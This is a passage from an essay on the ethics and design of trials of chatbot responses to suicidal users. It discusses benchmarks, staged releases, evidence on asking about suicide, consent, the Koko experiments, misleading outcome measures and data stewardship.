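These numbers would have to be higher because some people won't answer the follow-up. Only 41% answered in Koko's 2017 referral trial, and at that rate a company would have to enroll about 2,700 people per group to hear from 1,100. One company could probably measure on its own whether people contact help. To measure suicide attempts, several companies would have to pool their data or recruit far more volunteers.

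### Before anyone in a crisis takes part

Conversations written by clinicians are the safest place to start, because nobody in them is at risk. Researchers can use them to check whether a reply contains what clinicians want and to catch bad replies before release. But in DistressBench the user's messages are fixed, so the next message is the same whether the model was kind or cold. Rein and colleagues also had clinicians label the safety of individual replies within longer conversations, but the labels were too unreliable to use.

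The main safeguard is to keep some test conversations private. Rein and colleagues withhold half of theirs so they can detect models that have trained on the public half. Companies also shouldn't be the only ones to write and grade the tests. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement on this at a March 2026 workshop that included AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal.

People who have been suicidal may notice problems that a scoring rubric misses. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had taken part in a long phone-app study after psychiatric hospital care for a suicide attempt or crisis. The app listed regional and national emergency numbers. One participant found the list too long and suggested "maybe just one number" that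 someone answers at any hour. A benchmark that gives points for each resource would tend to score the longer list higher.

These reviewers can say whether a reply sounds cold or whether they would have believed it, but they can't be sure what they would do in their next crisis. Spangenberg and colleagues suspect that the people who agreed to an interview were doing better than those the researchers could no longer reach. Companies should pay reviewers, let them stop without losing their pay, and offer them someone to talk to afterwards.

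Reading about suicide doesn't seem to be dangerous in itself. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes an Austrian trial in which 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt read one of three articles. An article by someone who had been through a crisis slightly reduced suicide risk for at least a week, and the researchers found no sign of a short-term increase. However, that article was meant to help, and people who review chatbot responses will also have to read bad replies.

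Records of real conversations can show what people in a crisis write, whether they open a crisis panel and whether they come back to the subject, but not what happened after they closed the window. Comparisons between conversations can also easily mislead. If people who received longer replies did worse, it may be because they were already in more danger and had written more.

Most of these people never agreed to be studied. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbot conversations lack protections equivalent to those for American medical records, and that users often don't know how long a company keeps what they write. One safeguard is to have software count events inside the company's own systems and release only totals, with no figures for very small groups. Researchers should read whole conversations only with the user's permission. Even with names deleted, a mention of someone's job,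 town and sister may identify them.

### Releasing a change in stages

Once a new reply has passed these checks, a company can give it to a small share of users and watch the results closely before giving it to more. This works well for catching large failures, such as a missing crisis number, but much less well for proving that a reply is safe. If reviewers find no serious failures in *n* conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 conversations with no serious failures, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. If 1.2 million people then had one such conversation each week, up to about 1,200 of them could receive a seriously bad reply each week.

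The company should decide beforehand what would make it return to the old reply, and reviewers should check the new one daily at first. Even then, a staged release provides little evidence about which reply is better, because a celebrity's death, the exam season or a new model could change who writes to the chatbot from one month to the next.

If the company instead decides by chance who gets the new reply, the release becomes a randomized trial, and such outside events affect both groups equally. This is acceptable only if experts think both replies are helpful and don't know which is better, which researchers call equipoise. A trial comparing a crisis number with no help wouldn't meet this condition, but a trial could compare a reply that gives the number and asks about tonight with the same reply plus later follow-up, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

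### Whether asking about suicide causes harm

A trial has to ask people how they are, which worries many ethics committee members. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of them were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

The evidence on whether asking people about suicide harms them is mostly reassuring. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), which covered 13 articles, found no significant harm either. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found a small fall in suicidal thoughts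 after exposure to suicide-related content.

The same seems to be true of people at higher risk. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes Gould and colleagues' randomized trial of screening. Among students with depression, substance use or a past suicide attempt, those who answered questions about suicide were less distressed afterwards than those who did not. But *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* cautions that most laboratory studies have used procedures of low to moderate intensity.

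A chatbot may ask about suicidal thoughts several times in one night, so studies of frequent questioning are more relevant here. In the six-week phone study from the United States, participants received up to 18 surveys on some days and up to six on others. Their suicidal thoughts were no more severe on the busier days, and did not increase when they were questioned every ten minutes for an hour. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 83 young outpatients in China who were surveyed three times a day. Their suicidal thoughts became less severe as the number of surveys grew. The surveys may not have caused this improvement, because participants had also written safety plans and received calls when they reported high risk.

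There is much less evidence on asking children about suicide. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study by Hennefield and colleagues, who screened 192 children, aged ten on average, every week or month for a year. They found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts. However, among children with no history of such thoughts, the odds of reporting one rose by an estimated 4% with each survey (plausible range 0% to 9%). Very few of these children's answers reported suicidal thoughts, and the study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked, so it can't rule out a small effect.

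Averages can also hide a minority who react badly. Some of the people Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed said the surveys had triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, usually for a few hours. None said the surveys had led to a plan or an attempt. The effect seemed greater when suicidal thoughts were already strong, which is when a chatbot would be asking. Surveys several hours apart could easily miss an effect this brief.

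Fear of planting the idea of suicide is therefore a poor reason for a chatbot to avoid asking about it directly, especially when the user has raised it. The evidence gives less support to questioning trial participants every few minutes at the worst point of a crisis, so researchers should keep such questions few and let people skip them.

### What monitoring studies do when someone is at risk

Researchers running phone studies have already had to decide what to do when a participant reports that they may act on suicidal thoughts. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) found 23 such studies of suicidal thoughts and behavior. Many teams turn for guidance to the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020). Its panel included scientists, clinicians, lawyers and people who had been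 suicidal. They answered anonymous surveys before and after a day of discussion, and counted agreement of 70% or more as consensus.

| Question | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Should a study exclude people because their risk is very high? | 90.5% said no |
| Must participants agree to conditions, such as calling a hotline when at high risk? | 85.7% said no |
| Should researchers tell participants not to rely on the study to keep them safe? | 100% said yes |
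| Should researchers contact people at high risk directly? | 94.4% said yes |
| Should they respond to imminent risk within 12 hours? | 72.2% said yes |
| Should they request a welfare check through 911 when risk is high? | 50% said yes |

Twelve hours is a long time to wait when a crisis may last one to three hours. The panel allowed this delay partly because few research teams can provide staff overnight. A call from researchers the next morning is worthwhile, but participants also need help they can reach immediately.

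Teams differ in how closely they follow this advice. Chen and colleagues contacted people within 15 minutes of a high-risk answer during the day, and tried to reach the parents of those who didn't respond. They allowed up to 12 hours for reports that participants chose to send at night. *SIMON*, another monitoring study, gave participants helpline details instead of responding to risk in real time. It argued that there is no agreed definition of acute risk, and noted that its app uploaded answers only over Wi-Fi.

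That choice would be harder to defend in a chatbot trial. The chatbot receives the message at once, so the company can't use a poor connection as an excuse. The trial would also change what the chatbot tells a person during a crisis. The University of Washington's *Participants At Risk of Suicide* advises that researchers have a more direct responsibility when the intervention itself could increase distress or thoughts of self-harm.

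Safety calls complicate the results. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting people every time they report self-injury can defeat a study's purpose and discourage honest answers. In a trial, both groups should get the same safety calls. If the calls help everyone, the difference between the two replies' effects will look smaller than it is, but that is an acceptable drawback.

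### The Koko study

After its 2017 trial, Koko experimented on people in distress again in August and September 2022, when it tested a short exercise on users of platforms including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. Some users aged 18 to 25 were directed to Koko's chatbot after they posted any of more than a thousand words or phrases suggesting a risk of self-harm. The chatbot showed them a privacy policy and terms of service, which said that Koko might use their data for research, and asked what they were struggling with.

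Koko then randomly assigned those who seemed to be at risk to get either a crisis hotline's number or a one-minute exercise that asked what had upset them, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to. The exercise ended with a short safety plan and information about reaching a hotline. Among the 374 participants, people who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources.

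Both groups received help, and comparing the two kinds was reasonable. The problem was consent, which people gave only by accepting the terms, when Koko's system had flagged them as possibly in danger. The ethics board at Stony Brook University, where some of the researchers worked, decided that the university was not doing research on human subjects, because Koko had designed the study and collected the data. The university's team analyzed records without names. The decision may have been correct under the rules, but it seems to have left nobody outside Koko with a duty to protect the participants.

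Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it horribly unethical to try unproven methods on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the study did not protect people from exchanges that made them feel worse, and asked whether any participants had later died by suicide. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, replied that asking for further consent at that moment would have driven many people away from the resources. He also said that social media companies were doing too little for these users and Koko had looked at effects beyond the first ten minutes.

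Caplan's objection would rule out too much if it covered every unproven method, including giving only a hotline number, which nobody has tested against giving no number. Morris is right that a consent form is a bad thing to show someone in a crisis, which is a reason to ask for consent earlier. In the 2017 trial, Jaroszewski and colleagues could have asked when people first opened the app. Platforms with user accounts could ask months ahead.

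Koko faced similar criticism over a separate test of AI-written peer support. Edwards reported for Ars Technica in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of the language model GPT-3, without giving informed consent. According to the AI Incident Database, Morris answered that each message had included a note that a bot had helped write it, and that the test was exempt from the consent rules. People can learn from such a note that a bot helped write the message, but not that they are part of an experiment or that they can refuse.

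### Outcomes that can mislead

Since attempts are rare, most trials will have to measure something that happens sooner. Contact with another person is probably the best choice, because all four positions aim for it. Clicks on a crisis button are a poor substitute, because users may hang up while waiting, and a bigger button can attract more clicks without leading to more conversations. With the user's permission, the crisis line could use a one-time code to confirm that the user talked to a counselor. If the user called a sister instead, researchers would have to take the user's word for it. They should also ask the next day whether the contact helped, because some contacts go badly.

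Measuring distress an hour later gives more information about how the person feels, but about half of severe states would end within an hour anyway, according to the estimate from dense sampling reported in the Harvard Gazette. A company could truthfully announce that half its users felt much better after an hour even if its reply had done nothing. A comparison group lets researchers separate the reply's effect from this natural recovery.

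Koko's study had a comparison group, but it measured hopelessness after only ten minutes. Morris told the interviewer Jessica Kantor that hopefulness is Koko's main outcome measure. Hope probably matters, but someone can feel more hopeful after ten minutes and be in danger again within two hours.

In a trial of means safety, researchers could ask a yes-or-no question about whether the person is now away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. This is close to what the reply is meant to change. But the person may say yes to end the questions, or go back ten minutes later. The question could also prompt people in the comparison group to move away, which would make the replies' effects look more alike.

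Silence is the easiest result to misread, because a person who stops typing may have fallen asleep, called a friend, or decided to act. Several people told Spangenberg and colleagues that they would be unlikely to answer surveys in a crisis, or had stopped answering during one. The researchers also cite a study in which missing answers predicted suicide attempts. The invented figures below show how missing answers can reverse a result.

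| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered an hour later | 700 | 500 |
| Severely distressed, among those who answered | 210 (30%) | 120 (24%) |
| Severely distressed in the whole group, if 60% of the silent people were | 390 (39%) | 420 (42%) |

Reply B looks better among those who answered, but it may have driven away the people who were doing worst. Researchers should report how many people in each group didn't answer and show how the result changes under different assumptions about them. For the same reason, a fall in the number of users who mention suicide isn't good news by itself, since users may have stopped mentioning it because they learned that the chatbot responds badly.

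### A trial that could be defended

Suppose a company wants to know whether following up a referral helps. Everyone in the trial would get a crisis line's number, a question about tonight and a crisis panel that stays on the screen. A randomly chosen half would also get a message a little later asking whether they had reached anyone and, if not, what was stopping them. If anyone in either group said they had hurt themselves or were about to, the trial would end for that person and the chatbot would direct them to emergency services.

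The company would ask for consent when the user isn't in crisis, either in the settings or after a conversation about an unrelated topic. It should explain in plain words that the chatbot may respond to a crisis in one of two ways, that the study can't be relied on to keep anyone alive, who will see the data, and which answers could lead to a call. Participants could leave the study with one tap at any time, including during a crisis, and still get the chatbot's usual help. A reminder every few months would be sensible, since people forget what they have agreed to.

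Joining a study could also give participants some protection. *Proximal Risk for Suicide* (Sharma, Peck and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for staff to go through the safety protocol with each person before monitoring starts, then offer a coping app and details of crisis services. A chatbot company could invite volunteers to write a safety plan and choose someone to contact. The volunteers might then be safer than ordinary users, and people who fear the police might not volunteer, so the results would not apply to everyone. But recruiting people without their knowledge would be worse. The first studies should recruit adults, because teenagers would normally need a parent's permission, which would exclude many who are hiding their thoughts from their parents.

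An independent board should watch the results and have the power to stop the trial. The experts convened by Nock and colleagues could not agree on whether every monitoring study needs such a board, but most of those studies only observe people. The case for a board is stronger when a company is changing what suicidal people read. The board should include someone with experience of managing suicide risk and someone who has been suicidal, and none of its members should work for the company.

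The board needs written stopping rules before the first participant joins. Checking the results five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, so the standard for declaring a benefit early should be much stricter than 5%. The board can reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm. If there were 75 attempts among 5,000 people with the new reply and 50 among 5,000 with the old one, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 40 trials. The board should not wait for results from another 60,000 people before acting.

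Researchers would follow up with participants after an hour, the next day, a week later and three months later. If someone who had been at high risk didn't answer, a trained person would try to reach them, and then the contact they had named, if they had given permission in advance. This would be expensive, but a company that can't afford to check on the people in its trial shouldn't run the trial.

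The company should also register the trial publicly, name its main outcome in advance and publish the results whatever they are. *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, for example, is the protocol for a registered study of adolescents whose researchers have promised to post their results. They will also record any significant increase in suicidal thoughts as an adverse event and follow it until it resolves. A chatbot company facing lawsuits has a reason to withhold a disappointing result, so the board should have the right to publish it.

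If the trial is large enough, finding no difference would still be useful, because it could spare users a longer and more demanding conversation. With 200 people per group, researchers would miss a real rise in contact from 20% to 25% more than three-quarters of the time.

### Who should hold the data

The records of such a trial would include some of the most private things people write. The company already has the conversations, but it has a stake in what they show, and outside researchers can't check its findings without access to them. Participants at the workshop described by Saltz and Leibowicz repeatedly raised the idea of a trusted third party that would hold sensitive conversations and let researchers study them.

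Being a nonprofit isn't enough to earn that trust. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* describes how Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, set up a for-profit company that sold customer service products developed with data from its users, including suicidal teenagers. People who had texted in a crisis had little reason to expect this use of their messages. Crisis Text Line stopped sharing the data within days of a 2022 report about it.

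The holder's rules should therefore forbid selling the data, using it to train commercial models or building products from it, and an outside auditor should check that the holder complies. Researchers could run their analyses on the holder's computers and take away only totals. Nock and colleagues recommend secure storage with identifying details removed, but a trial also needs names and phone numbers for its safety calls. A separate team should keep those, so that nobody who reads the conversations can look up who wrote them. That team should delete the contact details after the last follow-up.
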